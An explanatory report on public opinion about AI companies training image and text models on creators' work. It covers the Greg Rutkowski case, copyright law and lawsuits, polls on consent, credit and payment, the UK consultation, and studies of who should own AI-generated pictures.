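# Public attitudes to corporate power in AI and the fear that companies will own what models produce

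## What people fear AI companies will take and own

Generative AI learns patterns from existing text, images, music or code and produces new material of the same kind on request. The companies that build it have gathered most of the existing material from the internet, usually without asking the people who made it. Many people object to this more than to what AI can do. They expect companies to take what others have made, own or control what AI makes from it, and leave the original makers with less work and no say. Illustrators voiced this fear early because image generators reached a wide public in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT.

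### One illustrator's pictures

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints dragons, wizards and castles in a classical style for games such as Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. He kept many of his pictures on ArtStation, a portfolio website for artists, and added short English descriptions to work he put online, which help people who use screen readers. MIT Technology Review reported in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) that the descriptions also made the pictures easy to scrape (collect automatically) and match with words. LAION, a German non-profit, included his pictures in LAION-5B, a data set of some 5.8 billion images from across the web.

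Stability AI, a British company, used about 600 million of those images to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. *On AI-Generated Works, Artists, and Intellectual Property* (Merkley, 2023) describes the method. The developers add random noise to a picture, like static on a television screen, and the program has to remove it and restore the original. They repeat this with more and more noise, adjusting the program's internal numbers, until it can start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a written description. Those numbers are the model, and they take up far less space than the training data. *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022) reports a comparison of over 100 terabytes of images with a finished file of four gigabytes. That is about seven bytes per picture, far too little to store them all, though it could be enough to store some of them.

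A user produces the output by typing a request, for instance for a wizard fighting a dragon, and adding Rutkowski's name to get his look. By September 2022 the website Lexica, which tracks such requests, had counted his name in around 93,000 of them. Picasso's and Leonardo's names each appeared in about 2,000 at most. If the complaint in a later lawsuit is right, the makers of a rival generator, Midjourney, encouraged the habit. The Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* reports that the complaint quotes company tips that told users to "try invoking unique artists" and offered a list that included Rutkowski. When Rutkowski searched for his own name online, he found pictures labeled with it that he had not painted.

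Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion away, even for commercial use, so users could sell the pictures they made with it. The company also sold premium access to the same model through a service called DreamStudio. Happening Media's *Open Letter to Cancel Christie's AI Art Sale* records that Christie's held an auction of AI art in February 2025, with 20 lots priced from $10,000 to $250,000. More than 6,000 artists had signed a letter of protest by the time Smithsonian Magazine covered it in *Artists Sign Open Letter Protesting Christie's Upcoming All-A.I. Art Auction*. One of them was Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco illustrator who had found her own work in Stable Diffusion's data. GZERO Media's *Christie's plans its first AI art auction* quotes Christie's reply that in most cases the artists had used AI in a controlled way, with data from their own work. The signatories objected to the models behind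 many of the lots. The weakest step in connecting artists' pictures to the sales is the individual lot, because it would be much harder to show that a particular lot drew on a particular illustrator's work.

The works used to train a model, the model and its outputs can each have an owner. Artists don't always own the works they make. Baio interviewed Hollie Mengert, a Los Angeles illustrator whose style a stranger had copied by training Stable Diffusion further on 32 of her pictures. She would have refused permission, and she could not have given it for some of the pictures because they belong to the clients she made them for, such as Disney and Penguin Random House. The US Copyright Office holds that "purely AI-generated material" gets no copyright, The Art Newspaper (2025) reported. Contracts can still assign rights in it.

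A company can also control what a model produces without owning copyright in it. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it decides who may use it, for which requests and at what price. In November 2022 Stability released a new version of Stable Diffusion that no longer responded to requests for pictures "in the style of" Rutkowski. According to Fortune (2022), the company had changed how the program encodes what it receives, rather than filtering the artists out of the data. Stability alone decided to restrict the style, but its control was limited because it had already given away copies of its model. After Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability to take their work out of its models, someone built a new generator for his style, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*.

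### What copyright covers

Copyright gives the maker of an original work the exclusive right to exploit it for a limited time, in most countries the maker's lifetime plus 70 years. It protects expression, meaning the particular picture or sentence, but not facts or ideas. Style is mostly unprotected. Merkley quotes an American court as saying that Picasso may hold the copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist may paint three women in the Cubist manner, provided they do not substantially copy Picasso's own expression of the idea.

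So copyright gives Rutkowski the least help against imitation of his style, which is what made him famous among users of these programs. The US Copyright Office received many requests to protect artistic style while preparing *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024), but it turned them down. According to the law firm Schwabe's summary, the Office said a new federal law against unauthorized digital replicas of people should exclude style. *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026), in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, argues for protection. Congress once extended copyright to architectural works and might do the same for style, or style might be protected under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. But artists have always learned by imitation, and a right in style would restrict people as well as machines.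 A studio with a recognizable house style could also use it against the illustrators who now want it.

Rutkowski, Ortiz and six other artists have sued Stability, Midjourney and two other companies. They mostly avoid the problem of style by challenging the copying done during training, regardless of what the models later produced, and by arguing that the model itself is an infringing copy. Judge William Orrick found the second theory plausible in August 2024, but, as the NYU Journal of Intellectual Property & Entertainment Law explains, he made it depend on whether the artists' works survive in some form inside the systems. Those seven bytes per picture therefore matter legally. Against Midjourney alone, the artists also argue in the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) that the company misappropriated their trade dress, a concept from trademark law, by generating images in their distinctive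 styles.

The same filing suggests how hard it is to trace one picture through such a system. Stability handed over about 100 terabytes of training data in more than 260,000 objects, with no index. When the artists asked for a guide, the company answered that it kept the data this way in the ordinary course of business. The artists sued in January 2023. On September 29, 2027, Judge Orrick will hear arguments for deciding the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), and he has not set a trial date.

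### The fear as an argument

Put in order, the fear has four premises:

1. Companies take people's work without permission.
2. Companies own or control what comes out.
3. The output replaces the people whose work the companies took.
4. Profit and power therefore gather in a few firms.

People conclude that this is unjust and that someone should stop it. In *AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are*, the writer and activist Naomi Klein (2023) accused the richest companies in history of seizing the sum of human knowledge available in digital form and "walling it off inside proprietary products". She added that many of those products would take aim at the people whose labour had trained them. ArnoldIT's *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* (2023) reprints the passage and her next sentence, "This should not be legal". That sentence is about what the law ought to be, so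 a person can accept it while believing that the companies have broken no law.

The premise about taking includes a factual claim that few now dispute, that companies copied work without asking. In a British case brought by the photo agency Getty Images, Stability admitted that at least some of Getty's images had been used in training, as the law firm Milbank notes. Whether such copying is unlawful is a separate question, which in the United States depends largely on the doctrine of fair use, and whether it is wrong is another. Calling the copying "theft" merges the factual, legal and moral questions. Merkley objects that theft deprives an owner of something, whereas these owners still have their originals. He then raises the harder question of what to make of a use that leaves the work intact but damages its value.

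Writers also disagree about how much any one person has lost. Merkley doubts that a single contribution has value beyond its part in the whole. Whitaker (2024), in *Who Owns AI?*, compares a single work to a single vote, which keeps its dignity in an election of millions. The comparison supports giving each contributor standing but doesn't help determine how much to pay them.

Ownership of the output is a legal question and control of it is a factual one, so one party may own a picture that another controls. The premise about replacement is factual and in part a forecast. Replacement also raises a moral objection that ordinary competition does not, since it seems worse to lose a commission to a product built from one's own pictures than to a better painter. It bears on fair use as well. In 2023 Merkley took fair use to be concerned only with the market for the specific work copied, not the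 market for human art at large. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), from the US Copyright Office, later read the statute more broadly. According to the National Law Review's summary, the Office thinks the speed and scale of AI generation seriously threaten to dilute the market for works of the same kind as those in the training data.

The premise about concentration follows least easily from the rest. It follows only if whoever takes the work can keep rivals out, and Stability's history is evidence against this. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, listed the key players of 2025 as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stability, a promising challenger two years earlier, was missing, even though it had taken the pictures like everyone else. AI Now attributes concentration to the largest companies' disproportionate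 share of computing power, data, talent and routes to revenue. They would still have most of these advantages if they had paid for every picture, so licensing could address the taking without reducing the concentration.

People hold some of these premises without the others. The stranger who copied Mengert's style was Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada. He told Baio that training on her pictures was legal and probably fair use, but conceded that it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". Mengert was sure that he had wronged her but much less sure that he could replace her, because the model reproduced her colours and brushwork but not the relatable characters clients hire her for. Merkley expects artists to suffer economically, thinks the training will probably turn out to be lawful, and wants to deny copyright to AI output so that nobody owns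 it. A survey that measured only whether people are worried about AI and artists would group all three together.

### Rifkin, Chiang and the commons

The language of this fear predates image generators. The American social critic Jeremy Rifkin did much to popularize the term "hypercapitalism", which means an economy where almost everything people make or do is privately owned and charged for. In *The Age of Access*, Rifkin (2000) predicted that people would stop buying things and instead pay to use them through subscriptions, leases and memberships. Ideas and images would be worth more than objects, and customers would become "clients" who buy short-term access to what they need. A monthly fee for an image generator fits this description. The economic journalist Doug Henwood (2000) agreed that money governs more and more of life, but replied that the new economy still ran on chips, screens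 and cables, and added, "Ownership still matters, too." His correction is not very reassuring, since customers can only rely on access if somebody else owns the machines.

Critics of AI companies often quote the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said in a 2021 interview that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* excerpts the interview, in which he imagined a world run on Scandinavian principles, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people there would fear new technology much less, because losing a job to it would no longer ruin a life, though he allowed that not all technology would become benign. The objection is that some fears would remain in such a world. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on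 Ezra Klein Show*, he was answering a question about superintelligent machines, and a machine that nobody can control is no safer in a welfare state. Mengert's complaint would remain too. Kalu made his model for less than two dollars and gave it away under an open licence. No corporation was trying to cut its wage bill, and Mengert was most upset that her name was on the tool.

Klein's image of walling off recalls the enclosure of common land, in which English landowners fenced fields and pastures that villagers had long shared. Critics of data collection draw the parallel because the open web also served everyone until a few companies found a way to charge for what they had gathered there. Unlike a fence that shuts out villagers' animals, though, scraping leaves each picture online for the next visitor. Rutkowski's pictures were also private property on open display. If they had been a commons,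 Stability would have needed nobody's permission to use them. The parallel fits better with what artists stand to lose besides the pictures, such as a search result that leads a client to the right person. By Rutkowski's later count, reported in PC Gamer's *Popular fantasy artist claims AI has ripped him off*, users had put his name into more than 400,000 requests, and the imitations were burying his originals.

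## What people think creators are owed for training data

Artists who object to AI training tend to ask for consent, credit and compensation together, but these demands don't always go together. Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, lets anyone train a model on its material free of charge but insists on attribution. India's government has suggested a compulsory licence, under which AI developers would pay to use any work they could lawfully read and creators could not refuse. Both cases appear in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since a person can want payment without caring much about permission, or the other way round, a poll on one is poor evidence about the other, and some polls that seem to contradict each other asked about different things.

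### Consent

In May 2024, YouGov asked 12,841 American adults whether AI companies should be allowed to use the open internet as training data, noting that it contains a lot of copyrighted material (*Do you think that AI companies should or should not be allowed*, 2024). Of the respondents, 44% were against, 20% were in favour, and 36% gave neither answer. Opposition differed little by party, with 48% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats against.

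The question leaves out permission, so it is hard to use as a measure of support for consent. A person who would let companies train on anything whose owner had agreed has no obvious answer, and may well be among the 36%. The result does show that few Americans thought being online was enough to make a work available for training.

People were much less sure what AI companies had done. YouGov also asked how often the companies have permission from copyright holders for the content they use. Some 28% said rarely or never, 22% said always or usually, and the other half gave neither answer. Among adults under 30, 13% thought the companies always had permission, compared with 4% of those over 65. So the first premise of the fear, that companies took people's work without asking, was far from common knowledge in 2024, even though the companies hardly dispute it. Many people object to the practice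 in principle without having a firm view on whether it happens.

When asked who would win the lawsuits over AI training, regardless of their own opinion, 40% of respondents named the copyright owners and 18% named the AI companies. Some people may think the practice is already illegal, in which case they would see a demand for consent as a demand to enforce existing rules.

More recent figures come from Great Britain, where YouGov asked 9,816 adults on March 7, 2026, under what circumstances AI companies should be able to scrape content from publishers and artists (*Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content*, 2026). YouGov had asked 5,406 adults the same question, word for word, in October 2024. The share choosing each of the five possible answers changed by no more than four percentage points over those seventeen months, even though lawsuits multiplied,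 licensing deals spread and British musicians campaigned loudly against their government's copyright plans.

### Credit

The non-partisan Pew Research Center asked 10,133 US adults in February 2024 whether programs such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E need to credit the sources they rely on for their responses. Fifty-four percent said yes, 14% said no, and about a third were not sure.

Pew then described seven things such a program might produce, and support for credit was higher for every one of them. It reached 75%, with 6% against, for a text that matches a journalist's report nearly word for word. Two thirds (67%) wanted credit when a program imitates the style of a living artist or author, and 65% when it imitates a famous author who died long ago. About six in ten wanted it for a film script in the style of a popular movie, for news that many outlets had reported (61%), and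 even for a summary of facts about the US population (60%). No sponsor was pushing for a result here. People found it easier to answer about a specific case than about a principle, and this may also raise the figures that campaign groups quote from questions full of vivid detail.

These answers partly reflect support for artists' rights. Two thirds of Americans would give an illustrator whose style an AI has copied some of the recognition that copyright law does not provide. But nobody owns the size of the American population, and someone who wants a source for that figure probably wants to check it. A dead novelist also gains nothing from being named. Some of the demand for credit is about honesty toward the audience and would exist even if every creator had been asked and paid.

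Whether a company can give credit depends on how its program works. Some chatbots search the web or another database before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation), so they can list the pages they used. An image generator that works only from the numbers it learned in training has no such list. Google told the UK government that such a model stores "learned relationships", not a database of works. Stability AI could publish the names of everyone whose pictures it used, but the list would be too long for anyone to read in full, and an artist such as Greg Rutkowski would be hard to notice in it.

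Credit without consent may also be unwelcome. Rutkowski and Hollie Mengert saw having their names attached to imitations as part of the harm. Pew's question about crediting sources does not distinguish between credit that recognizes an artist's contribution and credit that makes the artist look like a participant.

### Compensation

The most quoted British figure on payment comes from a YouGov survey of 2,221 adults commissioned by a publisher, Cambridge University Press & Assessment. The publisher had released the result by August 2025 under the heading *Public back firms paying for content to train AI models*. According to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*, 67% backed making companies pay for what they had used from content creators, and 9% said they should not have to. The publisher reported similar views in every age group and region.

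The press has a financial interest in the result, because it controls rights in books and journals and stands to collect licence fees. Mandy Hill, who runs the press and was also president of the Publishers Association, used the poll to argue that licensing works and that government should listen. That interest does not make the figure wrong. YouGov did the fieldwork, and a 58-point lead would still be a lead if the question were worded much less favourably. But the poll doesn't show who would end up with the money. The public backs payment to "content creators", while a licence fee goes first to the rights holder, which for a book or a commissioned illustration is often a company.

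A 2023 American survey by the polling firm Global Strategy Group may show stronger support for paying creators than it first appears to. Houghton reported it in *Only 42% think creators should be paid when AI uses their music* and guessed that creators would find the number "depressingly low", but the other 58% were not necessarily all opposed. If a third of the sample had no opinion, as in both Pew's and YouGov's American polls, 42% would be a clear lead. It is close to the 44% who opposed training on the open internet, a figure that looks strong only because YouGov printed it next to the 20% on the other side.

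Even so, the gap between 67% and 42% is large. The polls come from different countries and years, and by 2025 people had seen far more of AI and the dispute over it. It may also matter that Cambridge's result is about making companies pay, while Houghton describes the American poll as being about whether creators should receive compensation when AI uses their work, which leaves open who would pay.

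Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), prepared for SafeAI.org.au, reports a firm view among Australian focus group participants that the companies that profit should pay, not taxpayers or users. The research drew on six online groups in May 2026, so it shows how people reason but can't measure how common their views are. Most participants backed licence fees, and one man in Sydney thought it should be "the same as me buying a book". The proposal that all six groups liked best was modelled on radio, with a capped fee collected from the companies and shared among artists. The groups had more trouble with the possibility that companies would train their models abroad and pay Australians nothing. Many participants found it too abstract to discuss, though creators are in roughly this position in any country where the large developers have no training sites.

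The radio scheme pays artists but gives them little say over any particular use of their work. When the participants accepted this workable compromise from the moderators, they in effect chose compensation over consent, though they may not have noticed.

Talbot Mills also surveyed 2,010 Australian adults nationally in January 2026 and found that 72% were very or moderately concerned about copyright issues arising from AI training. But the pollsters had read out seventeen possible worries, from cybercrime to cheating at school, and each concerned at least 66% of people. Copyright came in the lower half of the list. A majority will say they are worried about almost any harm if the question involves no trade-off. Support for paying creators calls for the same caution, because it is easy to favour payment when a company would bear the cost. It would be more informative to know how many people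 would still want creators paid if the price of their own AI subscription went up to cover it.

### Two sponsors, two questions

In February 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, published a poll that seems to show the opposite. *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) reports that voters support, by a net 14 points, letting AI models "learn from publicly available online content", such as websites, news articles and images. Freshwater Strategy (2026), which ran the poll, gives it a similar heading.

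A net figure is the share in favour minus the share against. CCIA's plus 14 could mean 57% to 43%, or 30% to 16% with most people undecided, which would be very different politically. On the same scale, the Cambridge result is plus 58. The two polls do not conflict, because CCIA's account of its question mentions neither permission nor payment, and Cambridge's mentions only payment. A voter could support both letting companies read what is online and making them pay for it, so either press release alone would give only half of that voter's opinion.

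CCIA's result is better compared with YouGov's American question, since both are about whether companies may use what they find online. The net figure for YouGov's question was minus 24, a gap of 38 points. Part of the gap must come from the polls being taken in different countries, almost two years apart. But the wording also differs, as YouGov told people that the open internet includes copyrighted data, while CCIA's summary describes the material as publicly available content. Both descriptions are accurate, and a pollster can choose which to use. The verb "learn" matters as well, because it likens a company's software to a person studying.

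Wording can also influence answers in independent polls. YouGov's question on scraping told British respondents that companies extract content to teach their models "how to create similar content", which brings competition with the original artist to mind. In CCIA's poll, a majority said it would be concerning if Britain regulated AI more than other countries, "potentially slowing innovation" and driving investment away. Naming these harms in the question makes it hard for respondents to say they would not be concerned.

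In CCIA's release, people who use AI supported training on online content by a net 37 points, compared with 14 for the population as a whole. If the users are the 68% of voters who reported using AI assistants, net support among everyone else was about minus 35. CCIA concludes that the case for permissive rules will grow stronger as more people take up the tools. That could happen, but CCIA assumes that using AI makes people relaxed about training. It is just as likely that people who dislike how companies train their models avoid the products. If those people start using AI at work because they have to, they may keep their objections, as professional artists often do.

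### The UK consultation

Between December 2024 and February 2025 the British government held a public consultation on copyright and AI. It set out four options:

- leave the law as it is;
- strengthen copyright, so that training requires a licence in all cases;
- create a broad exception that lets developers copy works for data mining, including AI training;
- create the same exception but let rights holders opt out, with rules on transparency.

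The UK government preferred the opt-out plan, but hardly anyone who replied to its consultation agreed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 10,112 replies sent through the official website, of which 88% chose compulsory licensing, 7% no change, 3% the opt-out plan and 0.5% the broad exception. The government's report of March 2026 gives 81% for licensing, 10% for no change and again 3% for the opt-out plan. The figures differ because the later ones include preferences from the 1,410 replies sent by email, some of which had not explicitly picked an option.

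TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* claimed that "just 3% of the public" agreed with the government, but the consultation could not have established that because its respondents chose to take part. They had heard of it and cared enough to reply, and people whose living is at stake care most. Its 11,520 replies make it about as large as Pew's survey, but Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so that nearly every adult has some chance of selection, and then weights the answers to match the population.

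A large number of responses does not correct for self-selection. Suppose the public were split evenly over compulsory licensing and those in favour were ten times as likely to write in. About 91% of the replies would then support it, whether ten thousand people wrote or a million. The government's account suggests that something like this happened. Most replies reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and over 3,000 used template letters or survey answers that interested organizations had handed out. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions. The headline percentage therefore depends heavily on how many people each side mobilized, and the creative side was very good at mobilizing them. While the consultation was open, a thousand musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, with track titles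 that spelled out a protest against "music theft", according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025).

The replies are still useful because a consultation collects arguments, and some of these were good. The disagreement over opt-outs is about who should have to act. UK Music, which represents the music industry, wrote that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". One widely used template letter pointed out that small creators are the least likely to reserve their rights and the most exposed to competition from models trained on their work. The Creators' Rights Alliance thought that an individual would find it impossible to opt out large numbers of works. One difficulty is that other people may have reposted a creator's pictures on dozens of sites.

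Several AI developers disliked the plan for the opposite reason. They expected that opting out could be made easy, that many rights holders would do it, and that too little material would remain for the exception to be useful. OpenAI worried about having to check newly reserved rights before every training run. Objections from both sides left the compromise with few supporters, and the government has since dropped it as its preferred option.

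British law already requires permission for most of the copying involved in commercial training, so requiring licences is a less radical position than it sounds. Many respondents who chose the option to strengthen the law told the government that they were content with it as it stood. They wanted companies to disclose what they had used so that owners could enforce their existing rights. On the final count, 91% of respondents chose either the existing law or a tougher version of it.

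### What creators say

The largest survey of creators covers 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), a British body that collects money for writers. Publishers Weekly reports that authors were not necessarily against AI training on their work, provided they received fair compensation (96%), had given permission (91%) and got appropriate credit (87%). But 77% did not know whether a company had used their writing, so they could not tell whether these conditions had been met. Of those who knew that a company had used it, only 7% had given permission.

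About 81% of the authors ALCS surveyed would welcome a collective licence, under which one organization grants permission and collects payment for many authors at once. ALCS is such an organization and would have a good claim to run the scheme, and authors who answer their own collecting society's questionnaire are likely to think well of collecting societies. Still, it is hard to see what else would work for a novelist whose books are a tiny part of a training set, because she has too little leverage to negotiate with OpenAI alone and the company does not want to negotiate with 13,574 novelists individually.

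A collective licence conflicts somewhat with the wishes of the 91% who want permission, because a society that licenses everybody's work doesn't ask each creator about a particular use. Respondents seem to resolve this through a right to opt out, which 72% preferred to keep. Creators firmly rejected an opt-out in the consultation, but under the government's plan a writer who did nothing would have let companies use her work for free, whereas under a collective licence she would be paid. Much of the objection to opt-outs may therefore be that creators who forget to opt out would get nothing, which would also explain why payment came slightly ahead of permission in the survey.

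Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 2,000 illustrators, designers, photographers and video makers in the United States, Britain and Japan. Adobe makes Photoshop and sells an image generator, Firefly, which it promotes as trained on licensed material. It therefore has an interest in professionals adopting AI and being selective about which company's AI they use. The survey excluded people who were not at all familiar with AI, which probably removed some of the least interested.

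Adobe classes 41% of the creatives in its sample as the "pragmatic middle", the largest of four groups, although its headline claim is that most creatives are undecided about AI. Even this group seems fairly decided, since 86% of its members say AI has been positive for their work overall and most use it at least weekly. Another 49% of the sample belong to two groups that are keener on AI, and 10% are skeptics. Adobe says of the middle group that "they are still reachable", which suggests it sees them as potential customers.

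These customers use AI tools, but most still think companies should get permission before training AI on artists' work. In the middle group, 92% hold this view, close to the 97% among the skeptics. Even in one of the keener groups, whose members came to like AI through using it, 68% are concerned about copyright. These findings give little support to CCIA's hope that people will object less to training as they use AI more.

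Creative professionals differ more in how strongly they believe training requires consent than in whether they believe it. Among illustrators and artists, 48% strongly agree that it does, compared with 40% of graphic designers and 32% of video professionals. Yet video professionals are the most likely to see AI as a threat to their profession, which suggests that objections to training are not only about fear of losing work.

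## Who people think should own what a model makes

A person who wants artists paid for training data may still think the finished picture belongs to whoever asked for it. People who fear AI companies expect the company to own or control that picture, but few researchers have asked the public who should own it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2025), a study in which 432 Americans made or judged pictures for an online exhibition.

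### An exhibition with cash prizes

Lima and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They announced that the ten highest-rated pictures would go on display online and that each would earn its maker $25. The 95 "creators" learned to use the image generator DALL-E 3 and then made a portrait, a landscape or an abstract picture. They could generate as many versions as they liked before submitting one and answering questions about it. Another 169 people, the "invested evaluators", did the same and also judged pictures by four of the creators, which were competing with their own. The remaining 168, the "uninvested evaluators", only judged pictures. Evaluators could see every prompt (written request) a creator had tried and how long the creator had taken.

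Participants rated how far they agreed that each of four parties was an author of the picture. The seven-point scale was centred on zero, so a positive average means agreement. They then chose who should have the right to display the picture and to copy it, for commercial and for other purposes, and could name as many parties as they liked.

| | Average rating as author | Commercial rights | Non-commercial rights |
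|---|---|---|---|
| Artists in the training data | 0.58 | about 50% | about 50% |
| User | 0.51 | over 60% | over 60% |
| AI model | 0.03 | about 19% | about 27% |
| Company | −0.48 | about 33% | about 41% |
| Anyone | not asked | about 9% | 58% to display, 47% to copy |

Participants rated the company lowest as an author, and it was the only party whose claim they rejected on average. But feelings were not strong, as even the artists' score was little more than half a step above neutral. Individual answers also varied so widely that many people probably counted the company as an author. The gap between artists and users is too small to show which the public would put first.

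The company did better on rights. A third of participants would grant it commercial rights, and more would let it use the picture non-commercially. Participants could choose several parties, so many in that third may have wanted the company to share rights with the user and the artists, which is not the corporate ownership that people fear. About a fifth gave commercial rights to the model, which has no use for money, so some may also have read the question loosely. Only 9% wanted everyone to be free to use the picture commercially, which is roughly what US law allows for an image made purely by AI.

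The company may have scored low as an author partly because of the word "author". Unlike users and artists, a company is not a person, and someone can accept that Disney owns a film while denying that Disney is its author. People who think this way would rate the company below the model on authorship but above it on rights, as participants did here. Lima and colleagues suggest asking instead about the programmers who built the model, to see whether people would rate human developers more favorably.

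The instructions may partly explain the artists' high score. Every participant read that generative models learn from "human-created content" such as paintings and photographs. The researchers accept that this could have made the artists more prominent, but argue that an explanation without training data would be incomplete. The general public may think of the artists less readily than people who have just read about them. Scientific American describes experiments in which people who learned how AI art is made judged it less morally acceptable, though no less attractive. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) reports that people also shift some credit and responsibility from the artist to the developer when they hear AI described as an "agent".

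The participants were not representative of the country either. About a quarter had some training in an art-related profession, and nearly as many had some in computing. They judged only images, and users could not edit what the model gave them, which probably made the users seem less like authors.

### What people claim for themselves

Because the scores decided who won the prize money, the researchers could test whether people favour themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, creators scored their own pictures almost two points higher than other people did. Invested evaluators also favoured their own work, by about a point and a half, but did not mark down their rivals.

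This self-interest mostly disappeared when the questions turned to rights, which were hypothetical. People with a picture in the competition were no more likely than others to say that users should hold the rights. Getting them to share an actual prize with the artists would be harder, and Lima and colleagues suggest testing this. Creators may have shown some reluctance even over hypothetical rights, since their odds of giving artists the right to sell copies were about half those of uninvested evaluators, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

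The researchers expected people to favor themselves as authors but found the reverse. Invested evaluators rated other users 0.65 points higher as authors than themselves, and rated the creators 0.85 points higher than the creators rated themselves. Lima and colleagues suggest that people wanted to avoid the liability of authorship, although a landscape made in six minutes for a research project carries little legal risk. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) also describes authorship as a way of allocating both credit and blame.

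The researchers' other explanation seems more likely. Evaluators had looked through several people's prompts and the very different pictures the same model made from them, so they may have noticed how much the results depended on the user, while creators had seen only their own attempts, typically just two.

### Artists on work in their own style

Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, surveyed 459 artists between March and September 2023. They asked who should own the work if somebody else used a model to make something recognizably in the artist's style. The survey asked separately about the artist, the user and the makers of the model, so respondents could agree to more than one. Some 41% said the artist should own the work, 39% said the user should and 27% said the makers of the model should. The makers again had the least support, with 57% of artists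 opposed to their owning the work.

*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed the answers of the 252 respondents who were practising artists in the United States. 44% said that AI-generated work in their style should be their property, 36% disagreed and 20% were neutral. Copyright law does not give artists this right. The survey did not ask whether they should also own a human imitator's work, so it cannot show how much their answers depended on the use of AI.

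Artists were even more divided on payment. In the full sample, 23% said they did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit either, which was the most common answer. Another 18% would donate their work for training. About 12% wanted a flat fee and 11% a share of the model makers' profits. Another 9% were uncomfortable with every option, and only 1% chose a tax on those who profit from AI art.

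Half the artists surveyed by Lovato and colleagues needed no compensation. The researchers describe this half as caring who was profiting, which is an overstatement because it includes people who would donate their work freely and people who did not need the money. About 29% chose an answer that ruled out profit by companies or by anyone else. About 37% wanted some form of payment, a far smaller share than among the British authors in the ALCS survey. The samples help explain the gap, since only about 44% of Lovato's respondents called themselves professional artists, whereas ALCS exists to collect money owed to its members. Lovato and colleagues recruited many participants through social media, flyers and artists' groups, and the rest through a commercial survey panel, so their percentages are only a rough guide to artists in general.

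In the reanalysis, only 41% of the 252 artists saw AI purely as a threat or purely as a positive development, so "for or against AI" describes these people badly. One group of 18 thought it was both, wanted companies to disclose their training data, claimed ownership of work in their style and would still donate their art for training. Their position is consistent, because a painter can be happy for a machine to learn from her pictures and still object when somebody sells a new one that looks like hers.

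Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein make the larger claim that public debate about artists' rights leaves out the artists. They used Google to collect 125 articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents, cut them into passages of about 250 words, and used a program to sort the passages by meaning into 20 topics. They then turned the survey answers into short sentences, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers", and matched these to the same topics. About 95% of the sentences fell into two topics, one about authenticity and human creativity and the other about AI as a creative collaborator. None fell into the topics about copyright and legal protection.

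This is weak evidence that artists are missing from the debate. The sentences were mostly the researchers' own templates, and the program seems to have grouped them partly by how they sounded, since artists who thought AI was good for art were put in the same topic as those who thought it was bad. The researchers did test short sentences from the public documents, and the two sets stayed separate, but sentences from articles still differ from questionnaire answers. The documents also included interviews with artists and results from a search for "Artists suing AI companies". Artists who sue are taking part in the copyright debate, even if their complaints don't read like survey responses.

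### Labour, credit and attachment

An early explanation of why people assign ownership as they do comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. He argued that people own themselves and therefore their labour. When they work on something nobody owns, such as by gathering acorns or ploughing wild land, they mix their labour with it and make it theirs, as long as they leave enough of the same quality for others.

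This fits the claims of artists and users fairly well. Artists spent years on the pictures in the training data, and participants in the exhibition thought users had put in some creativity and effort, though they were neutral about whether users had shown skill. It is less clear why the company should come last, because its engineers worked hard too. A follower of Locke could answer that they worked on the model, not the picture, just as a toolmaker has no claim to a table that a customer builds with the tools. The company also did not start with unowned material, since other people had made the training data and often still owned it. And if cheap imitations leave illustrators with fewer commissions, the company has arguably not left "as good" for others, as Locke required.

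*What Makes Creation Human?* mentions two more philosophical grounds for authorship. A work can embody its maker's personality, an idea the paper connects with Hegel, or it can be something the maker communicates to the public, which the paper connects with Kant. The first helps explain why artists might claim a style as their own, since style is often the most personal thing about a picture.

Research suggests that ordinary people most often see preventing plagiarism as the main reason for intellectual property law. Fast, Olson and Mandel (2017), in *Intuitive intellectual property law*, asked 506 US adults to rank four reasons for having such laws. Preventing plagiarism came first for 39%, ahead of creators' natural rights (24%), incentives to create (21%) and self-expression (16%). American lawmakers mainly intend the laws to provide incentives. The participants knew little about the subject,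 averaging 3.3 correct answers out of ten on a quiz where guessing would yield 2.5.

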